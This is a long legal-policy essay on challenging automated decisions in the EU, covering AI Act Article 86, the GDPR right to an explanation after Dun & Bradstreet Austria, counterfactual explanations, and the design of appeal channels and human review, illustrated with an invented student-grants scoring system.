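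If the hypothetical grants office introduces its model in mid-2027 and does not change the design, it has until August 2030 to comply. A student it refuses in 2029 may get neither the notice under Article 26(11) nor an explanation under Article 86. Article 111(2) sets no deadline for a bank to bring an unchanged credit model into compliance.

### Whether Article 86 applies already

The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, and the amended Article 113 does not list Article 86 among the provisions that start on special dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page marks no change to the article. The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, though it is much less certain that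 anyone can use it yet.

On one reading, the right in Article 86 applies as written. The entries in Annex III are specific enough to apply without further rules, and the legislators could have postponed Article 86 when they delayed other rules. Their reasons for that delay also do not fit Article 86 well, since a university needs no technical standard to tell an applicant how it used a score.

On the other reading, Article 86 has nothing to apply to before 2 December 2027, because Article 6(2) classifies the listed systems as high-risk and Article 6 belongs to the postponed part. If Article 86 applied without Article 6, the exemption in Article 6(3) would not exist yet, so deployers would, oddly, owe explanations in 2026 that they would no longer owe in 2028. Article 111(2) is a further obstacle because it limits the application of "this Regulation" as a whole, not only of Chapter III, and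 every system in use today was in service before the high-risk rules started. A supporter of the first reading could reply that recital 39 is mainly about certification and product design, which have little to do with explaining a decision.

The second reading fits the wording better, so an affected person should not rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027. A student who is refused now can cite Article 86, but should also invoke the GDPR and any duty to give reasons under national administrative law. An office building a mechanism has good reason to provide the explanations now, because it will need the same records of how officials used the system when the duty clearly applies.

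### In the shadow of the GDPR

Paragraph 3 will limit Article 86 even after the dates have passed, because Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives this right for solely automated decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that, after the SCHUFA ruling, much of the need for a separate right in the AI Act had disappeared.

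That leaves Article 86 mostly with cases like the grants example, in which an official gives real consideration to an AI recommendation. The right is still useful because a body that avoids Article 22 of the GDPR by showing that its officials really decide will find it harder to deny an explanation under Article 86. The affected person usually cannot tell how much the official contributed, so the safest request cites both the GDPR and the AI Act and leaves the body to say which one applies.

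BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European umbrella group for national consumer organisations, asks for official guidelines to make the right more useful. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short, fixed period if they think they owe no explanation. A fixed period would fill the most obvious gap in Article 86, which has no deadline. BEUC also proposes that a person first obtain the explanation and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

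BEUC argues that, for that purpose, the explanation must let people recognise infringements of the Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data. Recital 171 supports the general idea by describing the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. But the article itself requires only an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A grants office can explain how its official used a recommendation, but perhaps only the provider knows how it validated the training data.

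BEUC suggests new legislation if guidelines prove insufficient. Adding a right to human review to Article 86 would certainly require legislation, because guidelines can interpret the right to an explanation but cannot create a right to a new decision.

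## Explaining a decision so that it can be challenged

Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, lets people ask a controller whether it processes their personal data and get a copy of it. If the controller has made a solely automated decision about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main authority on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

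### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated CK as not creditworthy enough for that sum.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

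The ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again. Vienna's administrative court noticed that the information was probably wrong as well as sparse, because the score disclosed to CK indicated very good credit, while the actual assessment had lost her the contract.

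The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

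### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice reasoned that people need the information in Article 15(1)(h) mainly to use their rights under Article 22(3), including the right to contest the decision, and that they cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced.

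The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The description must be concise and easy to understand, even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation is not enough on its own. The judgment does not stop a controller from adding the formula to a readable explanation, and a person with an expert adviser might want it.

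The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, notes that the Court interprets EU law and the national court decides the dispute.

The Court treated access to the data separately. A person who wants to check whether the data are accurate relies on the opening words of Article 15(1), which cover the data themselves. CK could therefore ask for the credit profile that the company had actually produced for the phone operator. Under Article 15(1)(h), the company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had shown her.

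The right to the data applies even when a human really decided the case, so a student can ask for the records and the score that an official had on file. But to get an explanation of how the official used them, the student may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act or on the authority's duty to give reasons under national law.

The right to an explanation also applies whichever exception in Article 22 permits the decision. It therefore covers the invented grants office, which relies on a statute, unless the law contains a restriction that is necessary, proportionate and respects the essence of the right. But under Article 15, the office has to explain its decision only on request. If it took the full month it normally has to reply, a student with six weeks to object would have less than two weeks left. Including the explanation in the decision letter avoids this delay.

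### Trade secrets

The Court of Justice of the EU held that if a controller believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot fix the result of the balancing in advance. The balancing also cannot leave the person with no information at all.

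The procedure prevents a controller from deciding alone what it may keep secret, but it is slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Federal Administrative Court and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the case then had to return to Vienna. A student who needs the grant for this term's rent cannot wait that long. It is usually better to look for an explanation that reveals no secrets, such as a list of the facts that counted against the student.

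### Proposed limits on access requests

The Digital Omnibus, which would also amend Article 22, could make the right of access harder to use. The GDPR already lets a controller refuse or charge for a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wants to extend this to requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), an employer could then object that a worker was only gathering evidence for an employment dispute. At present the motive does not matter. In a 2023 case about medical records, the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a first copy even if the purpose was to prepare a claim against the dentist.

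Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past cases where workers or regulators had succeeded. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information about how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose much of this. The researchers argue that the amendments would have given Uber better grounds to resist. Workers might have to make narrower requests, dispute refusals or pay for legal help to obtain information that their employer already holds.

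The study predicts which arguments companies could make, and courts might still reject them. But the objection is serious, because the employer or platform often holds the only evidence. BEUC's *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* also calls for rejecting the restrictions.

The member states' governments have moved towards a test of intention. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, would treat a request as excessive if the controller can demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. Examples include offering to withdraw the request in return for some benefit, or sending large numbers of near-identical requests solely to harm the controller.

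The draft recital also mentions requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure and requests deliberately intended to burden public authorities. An agency might cite the second kind if hundreds of people asked for their data after a batch of faulty refusals. It would still have to demonstrate that they intended to burden it, which would be difficult if each had lost a benefit. The draft predates the position the governments agreed in October, so its wording may have changed.

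A student who asks for an explanation in order to contest an automated refusal should be fairly safe under either version. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people contest such decisions, so a request made for that reason can hardly count as abuse. A worker who wants location data to prove unpaid hours is more at risk under the Commission's version.

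### The smallest change that flips the outcome

The Court's suggestion about changes in CK's data closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. A counterfactual explanation describes which facts would have had to be different to change the outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned $5,000 more. A controller can find such an explanation by trying different inputs, without revealing or even understanding how the model works internally.

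A formal definition appears in Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Let $x$ be the data that the controller holds about a person and $f(x)$ the decision that the software makes on those data. The counterfactual is the input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

A counterfactual explanation gives the set of data closest to the person's own that would have led to a different decision. The original method looks for the closest such input. Most later methods approximate this search and return an input that is close but not necessarily the closest. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this less of a problem when the explanation is used to challenge a decision than when it is used to give advice.

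The bars in the formula stand for a measure of distance, which somebody has to choose. It is not obvious whether two house moves are a larger change than one corrected entry in a register.

### The grants office's score

Suppose the grants office uses software that compares each application with official records and calculates a suspicion score. Every application starts with 20 points. The software adds 15 points for each change of address in the past year and 25 points for a registry mismatch, where the address on the application differs from the one in the population register. It refuses the grant if the score is 60 or more.

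If $a$ is the number of address changes and $m$ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$S = 20 + 15a + 25m.$$

One applicant has two address changes and a mismatch. The score is 20 + 30 + 25 = 75, and the software refuses the grant. Other data would have produced these results:

| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | Refused |
| No registry mismatch | 50 | Paid |
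| One address change fewer | 60 | Refused |
| Two address changes fewer | 45 | Paid |

If distance means the number of points removed, the smallest change that flips the outcome is removing the mismatch, which takes off 25 points, compared with 30 for removing both moves. If distance means the number of data fields that differ, the two changes tie at one field each. The choice of measure can decide what the applicant is told, even in a system this small.

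Now suppose that this applicant is one of the 240 students whom the office wrongly refused. She reported her latest move to the municipality, which has not yet updated the register. If the office tells her that without the mismatch she would have scored 50 and received the grant, she can spot the factual error and knows that it alone led to the refusal. She can then send in the municipality's receipt and ask for a new decision.

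She would also have received the grant with two fewer address changes. But she did move twice, so all she could learn from this is to move less often in future, which is recourse but poor advice for someone whose leases keep running out. With one fewer address change, her score would have been 60 and she would still have been refused, so that result does not offer even this recourse. It does show that if the office had counted one move too many, correcting the count alone would not have helped her.

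For a student who had never reported a move, the statement about the mismatch would only be advice to register the new address before applying again. Whether a counterfactual supports a challenge therefore depends on the true facts, which the office may not know.

Another applicant also scores 75, with a correctly recorded mismatch. This student has not moved in the past year. The two address changes on file belong to someone else with the same name, and with the right data the score would be 45. If the office's software measures distance in points and reports only the smallest change, it sends this student the sentence about the mismatch and omits the address changes. The student then receives a true explanation that doesn't reveal the error.

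### What counterfactuals leave out

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* examines this weakness in general. It defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. "Revoked" is shorthand for several remedies, including a review or a rerun. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

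Some counterfactuals clearly meet this standard. A rejected job applicant who learns that the software would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant has enough to demand a review. Other cases require more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his condition had lowered the result and that it had little bearing on the work.

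Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. Behm might also have got an interview with more work experience. A single counterfactual seldom serves for both advice and a discrimination complaint, because advice has to concern things people can change, while such complaints usually concern things they cannot, such as race, sex or age. The number of tests needed to cover every possibility also grows quickly. A model might not reject applicants for being women or for being Black but still reject Black women, so two attributes require three tests, one for each attribute and one for the combination, and five attributes require 31.

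The controller usually chooses which counterfactual to give, so it can pick a harmless one. The paper borrows the term "explanation hacking" for this. For example, a counterfactual about Behm's work experience would be accurate but would steer him away from the personality test.

The paper recommends a much simpler way to find wrong data, which is to show people their records and ask whether they are correct. This would have worked for both invented students. It costs little and does not depend on software to predict which fact is wrong.

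For other errors, the paper proposes letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. A case worker might have suggested to Behm that he ask about the test. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer other people's sensitive data. People who understand a model can also game it, and those who are already well off are likely to be best at this. The paper does not specify how much of this harm is acceptable. For a body that issues thousands of refusals a year, the case workers would probably cost far more than the software.

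### What would justify reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They take those standards as given. A school, for example, wants to punish only students who cheated but accepts a certain risk of accusing someone who did not.

By these standards a decision can be wrong in two ways. It may get the underlying fact wrong, as when a school punishes a student who did not cheat. Its basis may also be wrong, because the software used inaccurate data or estimated a probability that accurate data would not support.

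The paper proves that a counterfactual cannot establish either kind of error by itself. Suppose a student who was refused a grant learns that an almost identical applicant would have received it. If the two should be treated alike, one of the results must be wrong, but it could be the other applicant's. A small difference can also justify a different result, as when a bank lends to an 18-year-old but refuses a 17-year-old.

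Other common explanation methods have the same limitation. LIME, for instance, approximates a complicated model near the person's data with a simple linear formula, which shows whether each factor pushed the result up or down. It might show that asking for a larger loan had improved an applicant's chances. Under the paper's assumptions, this suspicious result would establish only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near this applicant, and most models are inaccurate somewhere.

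The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what should trigger a review and the other is about what should decide its outcome. A student might reasonably be granted a review because a nearly identical applicant would have been paid, but the review could still uphold the original decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal. The simplest is proof that the data were wrong, together with a calculation showing that the correct data would have changed the result. The grants applicant with the outdated register entry has both. To reject her case, the office would have to say that it does not trust its own scoring rule. They therefore recommend that people see the data used about them and be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. This resembles a counterfactual, except that the applicant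 chooses the input and can enter her correct data, whereas software that generates counterfactuals searches for the smallest change that would alter the result.

People may also have relevant evidence that the software never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. The grants applicant might show that she moved twice because her hall of residence closed, which the score cannot take into account. The paper proves that, with ideal prediction models, using additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real offices do not have ideal models, and the person has to persuade someone that the new evidence matters. A challenge form therefore needs a space for facts that nobody asked about, and a human needs to read them.

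The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers who train a model make some arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the invented office trained 100 such models on its past cases, and 70 would refuse a certain student while 30 would pay. Only one of these decisions is right on that student's data, so either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this student.

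That seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. The guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares. It can therefore never exceed 50%, so it cannot by itself show that the refusal was probably wrong. The calculation also assumes that the student's data are correct and that the office has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. It does not apply to the points system above, which people wrote by hand.

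According to the paper, the GDPR arguably gives people access to all this evidence already. The case is strong for the data themselves, and the right to express a point of view supports letting people add new facts. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* lends some support to testing other inputs, though the Court spoke of information from the controller and did not mention questions chosen by the person. The claim is weakest for disagreement between models, because the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which does not include models the controller never used.

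### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Both papers are theoretical, and neither tested whether people who read an explanation find the error. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments on a related question, in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model's predictions. The researchers varied whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight, and whether participants could see how it calculated the price or only the result. They designed the models to behave alike, so that differences in the answers would come from the presentation.

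Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information overloaded participants.

The result undermines the assumption that showing more of a calculation makes its errors easier to find. It does not show that a grant applicant would overlook a wrong address, because she knows where she lives, while the participants were judging apartments they had never seen. An office could test its own letter cheaply by giving volunteers an invented file with a planted error and counting how many find the error with each version of the letter.

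### A decision letter

The letter below is for the invented applicant with two address changes and a mismatch. It lists every fact that added points, because a letter giving only the smallest change needed for a different decision would not have helped the student whose recorded moves were someone else's. It includes both addresses so that the applicant can compare them, and it invites her to send information that the score does not take into account.

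An office worried about gaming could leave out the points but still give the facts and say that matching addresses would have led to payment. This is close to what the Court suggested for CK. But without the points, the student with the wrong address history could not work out that the error had decided the case.

> Dear applicant, we have refused your student grant. Software made this decision, and no official has read your application. The software refuses applications that score 60 points or more, and yours scored 75. Every application receives 20 points. You received another 30 for two address changes in the past year, and 25 because you gave your address as 4 Station Road but the population register has 12 Mill Lane. If the addresses had matched, you would have scored 50 and we would have paid the grant. If anything here is wrong, or there is something else we should know, you can object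 free of charge by 12 March 2027, online or by phone. An official who can change the decision will then review your case.

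## Opening a channel for challenges that people will use

A clear refusal letter helps a student only if they reply to it. In the invented grants office, 60 of the 240 wrongly refused students challenge the decision. So do 240 of the 2,760 correctly refused students, some because they misread the rules and others because they think the rules are unfair.

| Invented grants office | Wrongly refused | Correctly refused | All refusals |
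|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 60 (25%) | 240 (9%) | 300 (10%) |
| Not challenged | 180 | 2,520 | 2,700 |
| Total | 240 | 2,760 | 3,000 |

The other 180 wrong refusals never reach a reviewer. Even if the reviewers judge all 300 challenges perfectly, they correct only a quarter of the office's errors.

The office cannot see this in its own statistics. If its reviewers made no mistakes, they would overturn 60 of the 300 challenged refusals, or 20%. A manager who applied that rate to all 3,000 refusals would estimate 600 errors, while one who assumed that every unchallenged refusal was correct would count 60. The overturn rate can also stay the same when the channel improves. If a simpler procedure doubled the challenges from both groups, reviewers would get 600 cases and correct 120 errors, but the rate would still be 20%.

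### Why people do not challenge

People who do not appeal a decision have not necessarily accepted it. Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users, which Lyons and colleagues cite, covered 230 people who had appealed and 245 who had chosen not to. According to *Designing for Contestation*, some of the 245 did not know how to appeal and others did not expect a reply.

The survey's proportions are a poor guide to student grants in the EU. Losing a grant usually matters more than losing a post, and people with strong feelings about moderation may have been more likely to answer the survey. The law has also changed. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires most online platforms to accept complaints about moderation electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and forbids them to decide those complaints by software alone. But the reasons for staying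 silent probably apply to students too, since they can also be unsure how to object or doubt that anyone will read the objection.

An appeal channel may not work for everyone. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) studied people in fields such as activism and sex education who used automated appeals to recover content or accounts on Instagram and TikTok. It found loopholes that left room for discrimination.

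Court cases show a different obstacle, lack of access to evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) identifies it as the main barrier to a challenge in 126 of 168 lawsuits over algorithmic decisions (75%). People in these cases had an explanation but could not verify or dispute it. Not knowing the reason for the decision was the main barrier in only 7% of the 168 lawsuits. That figure probably understates how often people are left without reasons, because someone who doesn't know why they were refused is unlikely to sue.

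An unused channel can also protect a bad system from reform. During Robodebt, people could take their debts to a tribunal, but many never did. Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute's finding that governments have resisted reform by claiming that their ordinary appeals processes would correct any errors. In the grants office, ordinary appeals would leave errors uncorrected for 180 students a year.

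### Four frameworks

Researchers have proposed several frameworks for contesting automated decisions. They differ mainly in when a challenge should become possible and who should settle the details.

Lyons and colleagues consider challenges to decisions that software has already made. Drawing on the Australian submissions, they set out four matters to settle first: what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review follows. The process then has to be accessible, suit the context and fit existing law. None of the submissions described in detail how a person would lodge a challenge, such as by letter or online form, so the framework is more useful for identifying design questions than for answering them.

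*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) argues that people should be able to contest a system at every stage of its life, an approach called contestability by design. At a minimum, affected people and third parties must be able to obtain human intervention in a decision. But people who represent those affected should also be able to dispute the data and design choices before the system makes any decisions. At the grants office, a student representative might have asked why an address mismatch adds 25 points when municipalities can be slow to update the register. Changing that rule would help students who would never have objected. But representatives cannot foresee every error, so the office would still need a channel for individual challenges.

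Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, combine the two approaches. From a systematic review of the literature they derive five features of a contestable system:

- built-in safeguards;
- interactive control over decisions;
- explanations;
- a way to request human review;
- tools for outside scrutiny.

They add six working practices, from safeguards at the planning stage to third-party oversight. The framework is broad enough to serve as a checklist, but they call it preliminary and leave testing to later work. They also warn that a single consultation can become "participation theater".

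Kaminski and Urban ask how much of the contestation procedure the law itself should specify. They sort procedures into four types along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) defines. On the first axis, a contestation rule sets details such as notice and deadlines in advance, while a contestation standard only states that people may contest and leaves the procedure to others. On the second, a procedural right covers only the process, while a substantive right also specifies the grounds on which a person can challenge the decision.

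By these definitions, Article 22(3) of the GDPR is a procedural standard. It grants a right to contest a decision but sets no filing procedure and lists no grounds. A student grants law with a six-week objection period is closer to a rule. Standards adapt to different settings, but they let an organisation design the process for challenging its own decisions. Fixed rules seem better for receiving challenges, because a deadline or a free phone line can work the same way for everyone, and anyone can check whether the organisation provides it.

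*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* criticises the earlier work for concentrating on systems and paying too little attention to people's motives and organisational culture. People need to know how to contest a decision, and staff need to regard challenges as legitimate, because a hostile call handler can put people off even when the form is well designed.

### Where to announce the route

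The decision letter is the best place to tell people how to challenge a decision, because they read it when they need that information. A permanent web page also helps advisers and people who have lost the letter. Telling applicants only when they apply is easy, but few will remember months later.

The notice has to include instructions for contesting the decision, which users in Myers West's survey often could not find. The GDPR requires that the right to contest be easy to use, and merely mentioning the right would hardly achieve that.

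The grants office refuses some students because the population register has an old address for them. If it posts the refusal to that address, the students with the best grounds for objecting may never see the letter. The office should use the address on the application and also send an email or text message. Returned post, calls from people asking how to object, and objections sent to the wrong department are signs that the announcement has failed.

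### Who may challenge

Allowing only the affected person to use the channel protects privacy and makes identity easy to check, but it excludes people who are ill, afraid of the authorities or unable to write a formal objection. An office can accept helpers, such as a parent or a student union adviser, if the student signs a short authorisation. Requiring the authorisation to be notarised would in practice keep the restriction. If the arrangement fails, the first sign is likely to be complaints from advisers that staff refuse to speak to them.

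Many of the Australian submissions went further and proposed letting groups contest decisions, since an automated system often harms people because they belong to a group. Facebook's former "real name" policy shows why this can matter. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts how automated systems suspended Native American users with surnames such as Brown Eyes and Lone Hill. Many appealed, and Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the system stayed the same until the community turned to the press.

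A group challenge at the grants office could establish that one municipality had updated its register late, but each student's entitlement to a grant would still depend on their other circumstances. The office would therefore accept one submission about the shared fault and then check each student's file. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. The office would have to remove identifying details first.

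Organisations also use legal arguments to limit access to redress. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut many disabled people's hours of home care, and the state agency argued that they had to exhaust its internal remedies before going to court. Pi and colleagues report that a court rejected this argument. They also describe companies whose terms of service send disputes to courts in places that suit the companies. Where the law allows, an internal channel should be an additional option, and the office should say plainly if people must use it before suing.

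### Which grounds to offer

An office can provide a list of grounds for a challenge, a blank text box, or both. A list helps people who don't know what counts as an objection, and it makes challenges easier to sort and count. But it can exclude legitimate objections, such as that of the student who moved because her hall of residence closed.

For *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios asked participants in a large online experiment to contest unfavourable decisions by automated content moderation. Participants disputed the decisions themselves, but also the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

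The experiment mainly compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. The researchers measured whether participants thought the decisions fair, accountable and trustworthy, and whether they felt in control. None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions. A complaint form may therefore not make people accept decisions, although research on procedural justice gives reason to expect that it would. However, the 2021 study of content moderation cites research in which letting people contest an algorithm's division of goods did improve perceived fairness.

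Both results are about perceived fairness, so they don't show which design corrects the most errors. For example, an appeal that annoys people can still restore a student's grant.

The researchers followed the experiment with nine small design workshops for people from groups that content moderation had harmed: artists, LGBTQ+ users, and Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. The 33 participants wanted changes that went well beyond the form: people like themselves represented in decision-making, better communication and more compassion. An office could improve communication by letting people who challenge a decision speak to someone who can answer questions about the file.

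The best form for the grants office would probably repeat each fact from the decision letter with a space to dispute it, then ask an open question about anything else. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules filed by graduate student Kerry Thornhill in October 2026, gives an example from hiring. An applicant who learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve can dispute the record or how the employer applied its criterion. The form lists the wrong grounds if most challengers ignore them and write everything in the open box.

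### How much evidence to ask for

Asking for documents at the start saves reviewers' time, and some challenges are impossible to assess without them. But each requirement gives people a reason to give up. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a controller may ask for more information to confirm someone's identity only if it has reasonable doubts, so demanding a passport copy from every student would be hard to justify.

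*AppealMod* (2023) describes a system that deliberately makes appealing harder. Its designers worked with volunteer Reddit moderators, who were spending considerable effort on appeals from banned users. The system requires users to provide additional information before a moderator looks at their appeal. The designers expected many insincere or abusive users to drop out when asked for this, and they tested the system in a randomised field experiment on Reddit.

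This kind of friction is riskier for public benefits, because a student with two jobs may abandon a long form as readily as someone who was never serious. An office that tries it should compare the number of successful challenges with and without the extra questions. Suppose a longer form halves the invented office's challenges from 300 to 150. This saves work without losing corrections if all 60 wrongly refused students still file a challenge, but if only 30 do, 30 more errors stay in place.

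The burden of proof matters as much as the length of the form. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that its decision was fair and lawful. Robodebt letters did the reverse by pressing people to prove that they did not owe the money. It would be fair for the student to say which fact is wrong and for the grants office to check it where it can. The municipality can confirm when a student reported a move, so she should not lose her case because she threw away the receipt.

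### Deadlines, cost and language

A deadline lets the office close its files and plan its budget, and encourages people to object while evidence is fresh. A short deadline mainly excludes people who were ill, moved house or needed advice. Article 22 sets no time limit for contesting a decision, so the limit usually comes from national law or the organisation's own rules. The invented office allows six weeks. It should count from the day the student could read the letter, and accept late objections if the delay was not the student's fault or if the office later discovers a fault in the software. Many challenges in the last few days or just after the deadline suggest that the period is too short.

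The office also needs a deadline for its own answer, such as the GDPR's usual one month. Abiri recommends publishing timelines for review, which would also ease people's fear that nobody will reply. In the Australian submissions, some authors worried that slow redress would cause further hardship.

Fees deter frivolous challenges, but they deter poor people more. Even where the GDPR rules out a fee, a challenge can still cost people money through time off work, certified copies and calls to a premium-rate number. Accepting phone photos of documents removes the cost of certified copies. Free review costs the organisation money, and the software company Adobe told the Australian government that a duty to provide internal review could burden small businesses. That is a good reason to keep the procedure simple, but a weak reason to deny any review to people who have lost a benefit.

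An online form is cheap to process and can confirm receipt at once, but it will exclude people who lack a suitable device, cannot log in or find the official language difficult. Alfrink and colleagues recommend explaining the procedure in alternative formats. The grants office could take objections by phone and post and publish short instructions in the languages its applicants use most. Staff should write down objections made by phone and send the student a copy, so that they have the same standing as those made online.

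The office can find out which students the channel fails to reach by comparing those who challenge with all those it refused. If a third of refused students applied on paper but almost none of the challenges come from them, the channel is probably at fault. It may be harder to compare students by language or disability, because the office may have no good reason to record either. Advice centres and student unions can supply some of the missing information.

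### While the challenge is pending

The last choice is whether the decision takes effect before the review ends. Suspending the decision protects people from harm that later payment cannot undo, such as losing a room. Letting it take effect protects public money and removes the incentive to object just to gain time.

Suspending a decision to stop a benefit keeps the payments going, but suspending the refusal of a new grant gives the student nothing, because there were no payments to continue. To support students during a review, the invented office would have to make provisional payments. If it paid all 300 challengers, it would later have to reclaim the money from the four out of five who were not entitled, many of whom would have already spent it on rent. If it paid nobody, the 60 wrongly refused students would have no grant until the review ended.

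A reasonable compromise is to pay provisionally when a student has specific evidence of an error or is about to lose their housing, and to decide those cases first. In the comment, Thornhill also proposes protection against avoidable harm during review, and notes that Colorado does not already require it.

Contesting a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR does not suspend it, and national laws differ on whether an objection does. In Germany an objection generally suspends an administrative decision, while in the Netherlands it generally does not. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can require the controller to restrict its use of those data while it checks them. That would not pay the student's grant, but it could stop the office from using the same outdated address against her in another decision, unless an exception applied, such as an important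 public interest.

To find out how waiting harms people, the office can record how many withdraw their challenges before a decision, and ask those who win whether they borrowed money, moved out or left their course while they waited.

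## Making human review able to change the outcome

A reviewer can correct a wrong refusal only if they have the power to reverse it and some way of finding out that it is wrong. The GDPR has no rules on who should review a decision, what that person should read or how long the review should take, so organisations have to decide most of this themselves. But EU law now contains one fairly detailed model for review, written for people who work through apps.

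### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs authority to overturn the refusal and award the grant without permission from the team that runs the software. In the invented grants office, that authority has to go beyond correcting the score. Suppose a student moved three times in a year because her hall of residence closed and two short lets ended. She scores 20 + 45 = 65 on accurate data, so the software would refuse her again. The reviewer has to decide whether the law entitles her to a grant, which the score doesn't measure.

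Reviewers should not judge their own work. Even when software alone refuses a grant, the people who wrote the scoring rule have a stake in defending it, so the reviewer should not be one of them or report to them. Managers can also undermine a reviewer's independence without giving orders, for instance by counting reversals against the staff who make them.

The file has to include the application, the official records, the score and the factors behind it, and everything the student sent. Even that may not be enough, because a reviewer who sees only that two addresses differ has no more information than the software had. The reviewer also needs to be able to call the municipality and ask when the student reported her move.

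Reviewers' schedules have to allow enough time for difficult cases. Their training should cover the grant rules, the software's known faults and examples of refusals they should reverse.

A duty to give reasons helps enforce the other requirements, because an official who must explain why a receipt did not change the result has to read the receipt. The reasons must also be the reviewer's own. In its proposals for Colorado, Contestability distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, and asks that records of what the human considered be made at the time. For example, "Your addresses did not match" explains the score, while a reason for upholding the refusal would be that the municipality has no record of the student reporting a move and that she sent no other proof of where she lives.

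### Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive

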